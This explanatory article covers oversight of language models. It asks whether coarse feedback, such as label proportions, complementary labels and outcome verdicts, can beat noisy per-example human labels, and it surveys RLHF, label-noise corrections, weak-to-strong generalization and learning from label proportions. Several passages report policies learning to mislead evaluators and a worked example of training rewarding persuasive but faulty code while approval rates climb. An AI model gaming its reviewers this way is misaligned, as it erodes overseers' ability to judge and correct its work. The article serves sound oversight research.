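# Can coarser but more reliable feedback outperform per-example human labels in AI oversight?

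## What is coarse feedback, and why might a supervisor prefer it?

Developers train language models partly on the judgements of people who read a model's outputs and mark each one correct or faulty, or pick the better of two. A judgement on a single output is called a per-example label. Coarse feedback is any judgement that gives less detail than a full per-example label, because it covers a group of outputs, only one possible answer, or a whole piece of work at once. Examples are "Three in ten of these programs have a bug" and "I don't know the answer, but it isn't B".

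A supervisor who can judge every output correctly has no reason to use coarse feedback, since it gives less detail. But coarse feedback is often more reliable. For example, a supervisor who cannot tell which programs have a particular bug may still know quite accurately how many do.

### How human feedback trains a language model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, the language model, here called the "policy", writes new outputs, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

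Human error enters at the middle step. A supervisor typically sees two answers to the same request and picks one. The reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B, and a common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between them into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't account for whether those choices were good, so if supervisors keep preferring a broken program because it looks tidy, training raises the score of tidy broken programs.

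RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on the result of the check instead of human preferences. Developers still use human preferences, however. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. An extract from the system card of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions workers who do "preference selection".

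### Why single judgements become unreliable

People can usually say which of two short poems is nicer, but it is much harder to say which of two thousand-line programs will fail under load. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, lists complex code and scientific analyses as outputs that a human supervisor may lack the time or skill to evaluate accurately. A good programmer might find a fault in a week that they would miss in ten minutes. But reading the code does not reveal every fault. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

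Training can make the problem worse, because the policy is rewarded for whatever supervisors approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human evaluators approved wrong outputs substantially more often after RLHF than before.

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when that behaviour is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge" (UK AISI, *Learning Theory*). A LessWrong post by Ansh describes two approaches. Developers can strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having a second AI system criticise the output, or they can accept weak labels and try to get the model to learn the right lesson from them anyway. Coarse feedback is closer to the second approach, but it also changes the question the supervisor answers. Ansh suggests a similar idea in a footnote, that learning from a weak labeller might still work well if the labeller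 marks only the cases they are very confident about.

### An example: 10,000 code changes

Suppose an AI agent writes 10,000 changes to a company's software and 30% of them (the base rate) are faulty. A reviewer reads every change and misjudges 30% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. The reviewer rejects 2,100 of the 3,000 faulty changes and passes the other 900. The reviewer also rejects 2,100 of the 7,000 sound changes and passes the other 4,900. Half of the reviewer's 4,200 rejections are therefore mistakes.

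Someone who approved all 10,000 changes unread would also be wrong 30% of the time. A model can still learn something from the reviewer's decisions, because a rejected change has a 50% chance of being faulty and a passed one about 16%, but that is a small benefit for the work of reading 10,000 changes.

The company's 100 teams each took in 100 of the changes, though, and each team knows how many it later removed from the code because they caused trouble. One team removed 12 and another 45. The records give each team's removal rate but don't show which changes it removed.

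How much the reviewer's mistakes matter depends on which examples they affect. Random errors, such as a slip of the mouse, don't depend on what the example contains. Systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of example, so a model can learn them.

Random errors change the rejection rate in a predictable way. Let p be the true share of faulty changes in some category, such as changes to the payment system. The reviewer rightly rejects 0.7p of the category and wrongly rejects 0.3(1 − p), for a total of 0.3 + 0.4p. For the whole collection, where p is 0.3, the total is 42%, which matches the 4,200 rejections above. A category with a higher share of faulty changes still has a higher rejection rate, and anyone who knows the error rate can calculate the true 30% from the observed 42%. Given enough labels, a model can learn the same differences between categories.

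Now suppose that all 900 missed faults are of the same kind, in which two processes write to the same record at the same moment, and that the reviewer never spots this by reading the code. The overall error rate is unchanged, but the reward model now has 900 consistent examples in which this fault counts as good work, and further labels from the same reviewer will only add more. Training the policy against this reward model does not discourage the fault, and may even encourage it if code without the necessary safeguards is shorter and reads better.

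Random errors are the easier case, and Zhou observes in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* that most theoretical studies of wrong labels assume them. But UK AISI lists cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of human error, and few of these sound random.

### Kinds of coarse feedback

The teams' reversal rates, 12% for one and 45% for the other, are label proportions. A bag is a group of examples that receives one joint judgement, and a label proportion is the share of the bag that belongs to a given class. Learning from label proportions (LLP) means training a model to judge single examples when only the proportions are known. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the goal is still accuracy on individual cases. A model that could predict only each team's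 reversal rate would be of little use to a company that wants to stop faulty changes before they go in.

A vaguer judgement on a bag is "at least one of these is bad". If the company combines ten changes overnight and the software crashes in the morning, its engineers know roughly that much, assuming the crash didn't come from a conflict between two good changes. Zhou gives an example from drug research, where a molecule can take many shapes and its usefulness as a drug depends on whether certain special shapes are among them. Experts know which molecules qualify, but not which shapes are responsible.

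One-sided feedback confirms some cases of one class and leaves all other cases unlabeled. For example, engineers who trace an outage to a particular change know that the change was faulty, but a change that has caused no outage may be sound or may have a fault that hasn't been triggered yet. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a two-class model from confirmed cases and a pool of unlabeled ones. "Positive" here means the class that supervisors can confirm, so in AI oversight the positives may well be the bad outputs.

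A complementary label names a class or an answer that is certainly wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes debugging as a natural source of these labels. When nobody knows the cause of a failure, the engineers in charge of one component can often confirm that the cause is not in their component. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) also describes the partial label, a list of candidates that includes the right answer. If there are four suspect components, ruling one out is equivalent to giving a partial label that lists the other three.

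Another kind of coarse feedback is a single verdict on a whole attempt. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to produce one change, searching the code, editing it, running tests and editing again. In process supervision, the supervisor judges every step. Outcome supervision is coarser and takes far less of the supervisor's time, because they judge only the final result or the attempt as a whole.

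A supervisor can also compare groups without counting anything. An engineering manager might be sure that this month's changes caused more trouble than last month's without knowing the fault rate in either. In medicine, doctors find it hard to state a patient's exact probability of having a disease, and different doctors give different figures. Wang and colleagues argue that estimating the difference in risk between two patients is much easier and less biased. They offer this example as motivation and don't test it on doctors, but it is plausible. RLHF already uses the same idea when it asks people to choose between two answers instead of grading each.

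### Detail and accuracy

Zhou distinguishes "inexact" supervision, which gives less detail than the developer wants, from "inaccurate" supervision, which is sometimes wrong. A label for a whole photograph is inexact if the developer wanted every object in it marked. A label from a careless or tired annotator may be inaccurate, and the same label can be both inexact and inaccurate.

Each code change is either sound or faulty, so ten of them have 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. Ten per-example labels specify exactly one pattern. If the reviewer in the example provides them, and the errors are random, that pattern is right in all ten places with probability 0.7^10, or just under 3%. A correct count of three faulty changes leaves 120 possible patterns, always including the true one. Learning that at least one change is faulty rules out only one of the 1,024 patterns, while learning that none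 is faulty determines the status of all ten changes.

None of this proves that the count is more useful for training. Labels that are right seven times in ten are still useful, and a model that learns from counts must still work out which of the 120 possible patterns is correct. It can use differences between bags to do this. If the team that reversed 45 changes worked mostly on the database, and the team that reversed 12 worked mostly on the website, the model can begin to infer that database changes are more likely to be reversed.

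Coarse feedback is not necessarily accurate either. A team's reversal rate would be systematically wrong if the team reversed sound changes at the first sign of trouble or left faulty ones in place for years. A supervisor who gives up detail needs a reason to expect accuracy in exchange, and sometimes there is one. A reversal record reflects what happened after the code ran, which a reviewer reading the code can only guess at. The engineer who clears a component is answering a narrow question within their competence.

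### Where the idea comes from

Coarse feedback was studied long before people worried about supervising AI. It belongs to weakly supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with missing, coarse or wrong labels. Zhou says researchers study the field because labelling is costly. For learning from label proportions, Applebaum and colleagues also cite legal and privacy restrictions and instruments that cannot distinguish individual cases. They date the first formulations to at least 15 to 20 years before their paper. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) cites applications in political science, marketing, healthcare and computer vision.

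Applebaum and colleagues credit the recent revival to web advertising. Advertisers used to track users from a click on an advertisement to a purchase on another site. Major browsers have restricted this tracking and offer aggregate reports instead, so an advertiser may learn how many clicks led to a purchase but not which ones. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) uses Apple's reporting system, SKAN, as its example.

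In advertising, correct per-example labels exist, but the browser withholds them to protect privacy, so models are trained on coarser feedback. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) describes a tradeoff in which larger bags of examples protect individuals better but produce a worse model. Coarse feedback in this setting can at best come close to matching per-example labels, because those labels are already correct.

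In October 2025, Yin and colleagues applied the idea to a different setting, proposing weak supervision as a way to oversee AI systems whose work no single expert can check. Their standard example is a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease but can't name the true illness. Supervisors in this setting can't get correct per-example labels however much they pay, so coarse feedback only has to compete with whatever labels they can manage, which are a much weaker alternative.

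The mathematics could build on existing work on weak supervision. *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2025) fits fifteen existing kinds of weak supervision into one framework, and the survey by Wang and colleagues (August 2026) reviews several of them. Masashi Sugiyama, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the University of Tokyo, co-wrote both works and the oversight proposal.

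## How much harm do wrong per-example labels do?

The harm from wrong labels depends on the kind of error. A developer can make up for random errors by collecting more labels, but not for systematic ones.

### Random errors

The reviewer with a 30% error rate rejected a share 0.3 + 0.4p of any category in which a share p was faulty. For a general error rate e, the rejection rate is

q = e + (1 − 2e)p

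*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) starts from the same kind of linear relation between true and observed rates, in which labeling errors multiply any difference between true rates by (1 − 2e). Suppose 50% of the database changes and 30% of the website changes are faulty. With e = 0.3, the reviewer rejects 50% of the database changes and 42% of the website changes, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 8 points.

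A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap 0.4 times as wide takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels to detect. Here, just under 50 correct labels from each category would make the gap twice its standard error, the typical size of chance variation. The reviewer would have to supply just over 300. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)²:

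| Share of labels flipped | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Labels needed per correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Better training methods do not remove the need for extra labels when some are wrong, at least in the setting that *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyses. The paper derives the same factor for a simple classifier and proves that the number of labels any classifier needs depends on the flip rate in the same way. The reviewer's 10,000 labels are therefore worth about 1,600 correct ones, and a group judgement should be compared with that smaller number.

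A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true share of faulty changes from the rejection rate, since p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e). The same trick works inside training, where the "loss" is the penalty for a prediction that doesn't match its label. The developer replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − e) × loss against the given label − e × loss against the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

At a 30% error rate, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss against the given label minus 0.75 times the loss against the opposite one. Averaged over the random flips, the effects of the wrong labels cancel, leaving the loss that the true label would have produced. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives the general result that minimising the corrected loss on noisy data is equivalent to minimising the original loss on clean data. This equivalence holds on average, but with a limited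 number of labels, multiplying by 1.75 and 0.75 also magnifies chance variation, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

The correction isn't needed if both classes' labels flip equally often and the developer only wants the classifier with the fewest mistakes. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that the correction then only rescales and shifts the count of mistakes, so the same classifier is best with or without it. The correction matters more when the two error rates differ. For example, a reviewer who misses 60% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones will reject only 40% of a category in which every change is faulty. A model that predicts the reviewer's more likely verdict would pass the whole category.

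If the error rate is unknown, it can be estimated from the noisy labels. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, showed that the rate of flips to a given label can't be higher than that label's rate on any kind of example, so the lowest such rate gives an estimate. If a reviewer rejects 30% of the changes that only fix spelling in comments, where almost nothing can go wrong, then they reject about 30% of sound work. This method requires a category of work that is almost free of faults.

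The arithmetic also applies to preferences. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which train the language model directly to favour the answers people chose, without a reward model. Their theory assumes that the examples form two clusters in the model's internal representation. If the clusters are tight and far apart, a model trained on enough comparisons makes almost no mistakes until the flip rate, e, gets close to 50%. With looser clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least about as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)².

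Im and Li checked this by randomly flipping labels in existing datasets and training Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They compared two behaviours, and the one with better-separated clusters tolerated more flips. They also cite an estimate that 25–30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular human preference dataset, are wrong. If all those errors were random, a developer would need four to six times as many comparisons as with correct labels, which is expensive but something many developers could afford.

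### Systematic errors

Suppose another reviewer is much more accurate overall but approves any change that comes with a persuasive explanation, with a confident summary, a neat diagram and an answer to every obvious objection. Of the 10,000 changes, 1,500 come with such an explanation. The reviewer approves them all, though 900 are faulty and only 600 are sound. The reviewer judges the other 8,500 correctly, rejecting 2,100 faulty changes and approving 6,400 sound ones. Only 900 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of 9%.

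| | Persuasive changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faulty changes | 60% | 25% |
| Rejection rate of the persuadable reviewer | 0% | 25% |
| Rejection rate of a reviewer with 30% random errors | 54% | 40% |

A model trained on the persuadable reviewer's labels learns to treat a persuasive explanation as a strong sign of sound code, when it is a sign of faulty code. The other reviewer is wrong more than three times as often, yet a model trained on their labels ranks the two groups correctly. Collecting 100,000 labels from the persuadable reviewer would only make the model more confident in its mistake, because 9,000 of them would be wrong in the same way.

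The correction for random errors makes the comparison between the two groups worse. Suppose the company learns that this reviewer misses 30% of all faults and never rejects sound work. Dividing each rejection rate by 0.7 gives an estimate of 0% faulty for the persuasive changes and 35% for the rest. The overall estimate of 30% is correct, but the correction assigns every missed fault to the wrong group.

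*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reviews a better correction, which uses a separate error rate for each kind of example, but even this fails on persuasive changes. The formula divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. On persuasive changes, the reviewer misses 100% of faults and wrongly rejects 0% of sound work, so the divisor is zero. Because the reviewer approves every persuasive change, the verdicts contain no information about which ones are faulty.

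The damage grows when developers use the labels to train a policy. Before training, 15% of the changes are persuasive, 70% of all changes are sound, and the reviewer approves 79%. If training raises the persuasive share to 80% and the fault rate within each group stays the same, approval rises to 95% while the share of sound changes falls to 47%. A developer who watches only the approval rate will think training is going well.

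### Can a strong model see past its supervisor's mistakes?

The example assumes that the model learns whatever pattern fits the labels. But a large language model is trained on a great deal of code before it is trained on labels, and may already be able to tell fairly well which changes are faulty. If so, the labels only have to teach it that the task is to identify faulty changes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this hope at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger "student" on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, then measured how much of the performance gap between it and the supervisor the student had closed. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the large model trained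 on correct labels 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. The preference-data result is less encouraging for oversight because human labels enter RLHF through this kind of data.

Burns and colleagues also varied the pattern of errors while keeping their number fixed. They trained simple classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representations of science questions. The student did little better than the supervisor when the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, which let the student reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student did much better than its labels when the researchers instead made the errors by flipping correct labels at random, leaving the labels as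 accurate as the supervisor's.

In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence beginning "I think this is". This made copying the supervisor trivial, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident disagreement had raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here it raised recovery to only 0.046.

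Students often learned the intended task early in training and the supervisor's errors later. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy could peak and start falling before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that the weak model's quality limits the student and that a student trained for too long fits the weak model's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the leading explanations for the gains, along with the student's greater capacity and stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels.

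In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small language model's.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by linear methods. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. For example, a student that cannot represent "persuasive explanation" could not learn to reward it. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabeled data may not reveal which supervisor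 to trust, because two situations can look identical but require opposite choices. A modest number of correct labels can show which choice is right. The proofs do not cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

The newest results are much better than those of 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI research agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, then found a method that recovered 0.97 within five days. A large reservation is that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so correct answers guided the search even if the agents never saw them. When Wen and colleagues applied another of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

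### Unreliable comparisons and better ways to use them

Classification is simpler than the training that language models usually receive. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested two standard stages of that training. The model first learns to reproduce example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then trains on comparisons between answers, in this case with DPO. Small language models supplied both the example answers and the comparisons used to train larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

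After fine-tuning, the larger model beat its supervisor in all four settings, though it remained well below a model fine-tuned on correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and in some cases made the model worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with comparisons that always favoured the better answer, and this time DPO improved the model.

They attribute this to DPO's penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. A weak penalty lets the model fit the supervisor's mistaken preferences, while a strong one keeps it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it picked up from the example answers.

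Iterative label refinement uses the same kind of comparison to repair the example answers instead. The developer splits the examples into two halves, trains a model on each, and has each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing one. The new answers the supervisor prefers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the data per round in the simulated tests. The developer then trains a fresh model on the revised set and repeats the process. The data improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time.

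Refinement beat DPO in all four settings. Ye and colleagues then tested it with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described woodland missing from maps instead of the machine-learning method. A worker later replaced this answer with the model's explanation of the method. Over two rounds, refinement again did better than DPO.

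The human study is only a partial test of oversight, because the workers were limited by time rather than ability. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with reliable comparisons, so the workers may have found the comparisons fairly easy. They also did not test RLHF with a separate reward model. Still, supervisors gave the same kind of judgement in both methods, and one method got much better results from it. Coarse feedback should therefore have to beat a method that uses per-example labels well, not just DPO trained on bad comparisons.

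The supervisor's judgements were also worth having. When Ye and colleagues replaced old answers with new ones without asking the supervisor, performance fell.

### Repairing the labels or buying better ones

A defender of detailed labels can go further and argue that if some labels are bad, we should find the good ones and discard the rest.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filtered a weak model's labels with a small network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether each label is correct. They trained the network on related questions with known answers and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. In one test, a weak model with 43% accuracy labelled general-knowledge questions for a 13-billion-parameter student. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training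 on the filtered labels and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Across eight pairs of models, the filtered labels did as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

These are strong results, but the method is hard to transfer to human reviewers, who have no internal activations for a developer to read. The nearest substitute is to ask reviewers how confident they feel. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected weak labels for mathematics problems by the weak model's stated confidence, the student did slightly worse than with random selection in all four settings. People's confidence may track their accuracy better than a small language model's does, but the persuadable reviewer would presumably feel most confident about the changes that fooled them.

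The other option is to pay for quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways to spend a fixed budget when a correct label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. The dollars are notional, since a correct label on a hard task may cost far more. A small model produced the weak labels, and Llama-3 8B trained first on these and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three language tasks:

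| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose call small budgets "quantity-dominant", because a developer does best to buy only weak labels, and large ones "quality-dominant". Budgets in between are "mixed", and a combination of weak and correct labels beats either kind alone. If 90% of the labels are weak, $257 buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and a little more than half the money goes to the correct labels. The weak labels teach the model what the task is about, and after that another dollar is better spent on a correct label.

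Larger models seem to need fewer correct labels. Ten brought GPT-4o-mini to 92% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget the researchers could try. This seriously challenges the case for coarse feedback, because if a capable model needs only a handful of correct examples, a supervisor who can produce them may have little use for anything else. But the test covers familiar academic subjects, which the model probably already knew well. Mallen and Belrose caution that most such benchmarks resemble pretraining data, which may not be true of a hidden fault in a new codebase.

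*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many machine labels at every step of training. It also has the machine label the examples that people have already judged, to measure how far the machine's labels push the model in the wrong direction. Earlier methods used this overlap to cancel the machine's bias completely. That makes the result depend heavily on chance variation in the few human labels, and beyond a certain point, adding machine labels doesn't reduce this effect.

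ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less chance variation. When machine labels are plentiful, the ideal weight on the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the machine's bias, n is the number of human labels in a training step, and S is the variation in the human signal that the machine's labels do not account for. Suppose B² is 0.01 and S is 1. With 10 human labels, the correction gets a weight of 0.09, so the model mostly follows the machine. With 100, it gets 0.5. In practice nobody knows B or S in advance, so the method adjusts the weights during training.

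Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for 1% of the examples and simulated machine labels for the rest, with 20% of the machine labels flipped at random. The model reached 77% accuracy, compared with 64% for the human labels alone and 70% for the best earlier method. In a DPO test with 10% of the machine labels flipped, combining them with human labels for 5% of the examples gave 72%, while six times as many human labels alone gave 68%.

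Frankel and colleagues also tested systematic errors, using small reward models as labellers whose mistakes favoured certain styles, such as long answers. One of these agreed with people 66% of the time. Pooling its labels with the human ones scored 64%, compared with 66% for human labels alone and 73% for ABC-Align. ABC-Align still scored 71% with an untrained labeller that agreed with people only half the time. Such labels should contain almost no information, so part of the method's advantage may come from steadier training rather than from information in the machine's labels.

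All these repairs need some correct labels. ABC-Align takes the human labels as the standard and corrects the machine towards them. If the persuadable reviewer supplied those labels, the method would correct the machine whenever it rejected a persuasive fault that the reviewer had approved. The company would need labels from someone who can find the faults, such as an engineer who spends a week on each change. At that rate, 300 labels would take one engineer about six years.

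## How can a model learn to judge single outputs from group proportions?

The company's removal records, by contrast, cost nothing extra. Learning from label proportions (LLP) can use the counts in these records, such as one team's 45 removals and another's 12, to train a model that judges individual changes.

### Why it is possible at all

Suppose there are two overnight batches of three changes each. The first contains two website changes and one database change, and exactly one of the three is faulty. The second contains three website changes, all sound. If all website changes are alike, the fault in the first batch must be in the database change, although nobody has inspected it.

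Real changes of one kind are not all alike, so counts usually reveal rates instead. Suppose the team that removed 45 changes had made 80 database changes and 20 website changes, while the team that removed 12 had made 14 and 86. If a share d of database changes and a share w of website changes are faulty, then

80d + 20w = 45

14d + 86w = 12

The only solution is d = 0.55 and w = 0.05. With these rates, a model can already sort single changes better than chance.

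This works only because the teams made different mixes of changes. If each had made 50 changes of each kind, the left-hand sides would be identical and we couldn't solve for d and w separately. The method also assumes that a database change is equally likely to be faulty whichever team wrote it. If the first team is simply careless, the solution wrongly attributes its extra faults to database changes.

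The same principle applies to a neural network, which uses thousands of features instead of two categories. It applies one rule to every change, and training adjusts that rule to fit the counts in all the bags. But fitting the counts is not enough. If 30% of every bag is faulty, a model that gives every change a 30% chance of being faulty fits every bag perfectly but cannot tell any two changes apart. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* warns that a good predictor of bags can be a very bad predictor of single examples.

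### Proportion matching

The simplest method is proportion matching. The model estimates the probability of a fault for each change in a bag, and training penalises the distance between the average estimate and the bag's true proportion. Suppose the estimates for four changes are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and one of the four is faulty. The average estimate is 0.4, but the true proportion is 0.25. With a squared penalty, training pushes all four estimates down equally hard, because the proportion doesn't show which ones are too high. The model learns to distinguish faulty changes from sound ones only by fitting many bags with different contents.

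Zhang, Wang and Scott (2022), in *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise*, call this the dominant approach but say it has little theoretical basis. It can go wrong when the bags are random. A model's mean squared error on single examples has two parts. The first is the square of its average error, which is zero if the model predicts the right number of faults overall. The second is the variance of its errors, which is smaller if the model can tell faulty changes from sound ones. Averaging over a bag of k examples leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. With bags of 100, proportion matching therefore gives the second part, which matters most here, a hundredth of the weight it has in the single-example error.

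If the model can represent the true probabilities, this does no harm in the long run, because the true probabilities minimise both parts. If it can only approximate them, proportion matching may lead it to the wrong compromise.

### Turning a count into labels

The second method, EasyLLP, gives every example in a bag a corrected label. Suppose a bag holds 10 changes and the base rate of faults is 30%. For any one change, the other nine contain 2.7 faults on average. The corrected label is the bag's fault count minus 2.7, which on average equals the true label of 1 for a faulty change or 0 for a sound one.

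In general, if a is the bag's proportion and p the base rate, the surrogate label is

ka − (k − 1)p = k(a − p) + p

The developer doesn't need to know p in advance, since the average of all the bag proportions is a good estimate of it.

A bag with five faults gives each of its ten changes a surrogate label of 2.3, and a bag with one fault gives each a label of −1.7. Training can use these labels even though they fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The loss for a change with surrogate label s is s times the loss against "faulty" plus (1 − s) times the loss against "sound". For a label of 2.3, the weights are 2.3 and −1.3. The loss is correct on average, though wrong for nearly every single example, as with the correction for a reviewer's random errors.

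The drawback is that the surrogate label is noisy, because the number of faults among the other examples in the bag varies by chance. Its variance is kp(1 − p), where k is the bag size and p is the base rate. With a base rate of 30%, the standard deviation is about 1.4 for bags of 10 and 4.6 for bags of 100, while the difference between a faulty and a sound change remains 1. The standard deviation grows more slowly when one class is rare. At a base rate of 1%, it is only about 1 for a bag of 100.

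The negative weights cause another problem because they let the estimated loss fall below zero, which a true loss of this kind cannot do. *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this leads to severe overfitting. In the original EasyLLP experiments, accuracy declined as training went on, so the researchers reported the best test accuracy from any round, which can only be identified with correct labels.

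Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, found a way to stop the variance from growing. They compare each bag with what is normal. In the bag of ten with five faults, there are two more faults than the usual three. Suppose the model predicts three faults for an average bag but 4.2 for this one, a surplus of 1.2. The loss for the bag is

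(actual surplus − predicted surplus)² / k + (model's average prediction − p)²

or 0.8²/10 + 0 = 0.064. The gap between the two surpluses typically grows with the square root of k, so its square grows in proportion to k, and dividing by k cancels the growth. The loss still equals the squared error on single examples on average, and both parts of that error get their proper weight back.

In a simulation, the variance of this estimate stayed near 0.034 for bags of 2 to 128 examples and rose only to 0.055 for bags of 256. The variances of EasyLLP and another earlier method grew in proportion to bag size. Applebaum and colleagues then obtained the same stability for more than two classes and for a wide range of losses, including log loss, a common choice for training classifiers.

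### Treating two bags as two noisy classes

Scott and Zhang proposed a third method in 2020. The developer labels all 100 changes from the first team "faulty" and all 100 from the second team "sound". This mislabels 12 of the teams' 57 faulty changes (21%) and 55 of their 143 sound changes (38%). Because these error rates are known, the developer can apply the corrections for noisy labels to the per-example labels.

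The same idea can be written as two equations. Let L₁ be the model's average loss on the first team's changes if all of them count as faulty, and L₂ the same for the second team. Each is a mixture of F, the average loss on truly faulty changes, and S, the average loss on sound ones:

L₁ = 0.45F + 0.55S

L₂ = 0.12F + 0.88S

Solving for F gives (0.88L₁ − 0.55L₂) / 0.33, so the developer can calculate the model's loss on the faulty changes without knowing which ones they are. A second pair of equations, in which every change counts as sound, gives the loss on the truly sound changes.

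The divisor, 0.33, is the difference between the two proportions. If the teams had removed 31 and 30 changes, the developer would have to divide by 0.01, which magnifies every chance variation a hundredfold. The method therefore needs bags that differ by more than chance. Random bags do not, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues exclude this approach from their setting.

When there are many bags, Scott and Zhang pair them and add the pairs' losses. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes by grouping as many bags as there are classes. The bags in a group must have sufficiently different proportions, and some weighted average of them must match the class shares of the whole population. Zhang and colleagues also correct the predictions instead of the loss. If the model gives a change a 90% chance of being faulty, the known error rates imply a 75% chance that it came from the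 first team, and training compares this prediction with the actual team.

A second condition, which is easier to overlook, is that faulty changes must look the same in every bag, and so must sound ones. The two teams violate this because most of the first team's faults are in the database. Of the 94 database changes, 80 came from the first team, so 85% of them get the label "faulty". Correcting for the known error rates then gives a fault rate of 115%, when the true rate is 55%. The equations for d and w gave the right answer from the same records because they rested on a different assumption, that each kind of work has the same fault rate in both teams. A developer has to decide which assumption fits the bags.

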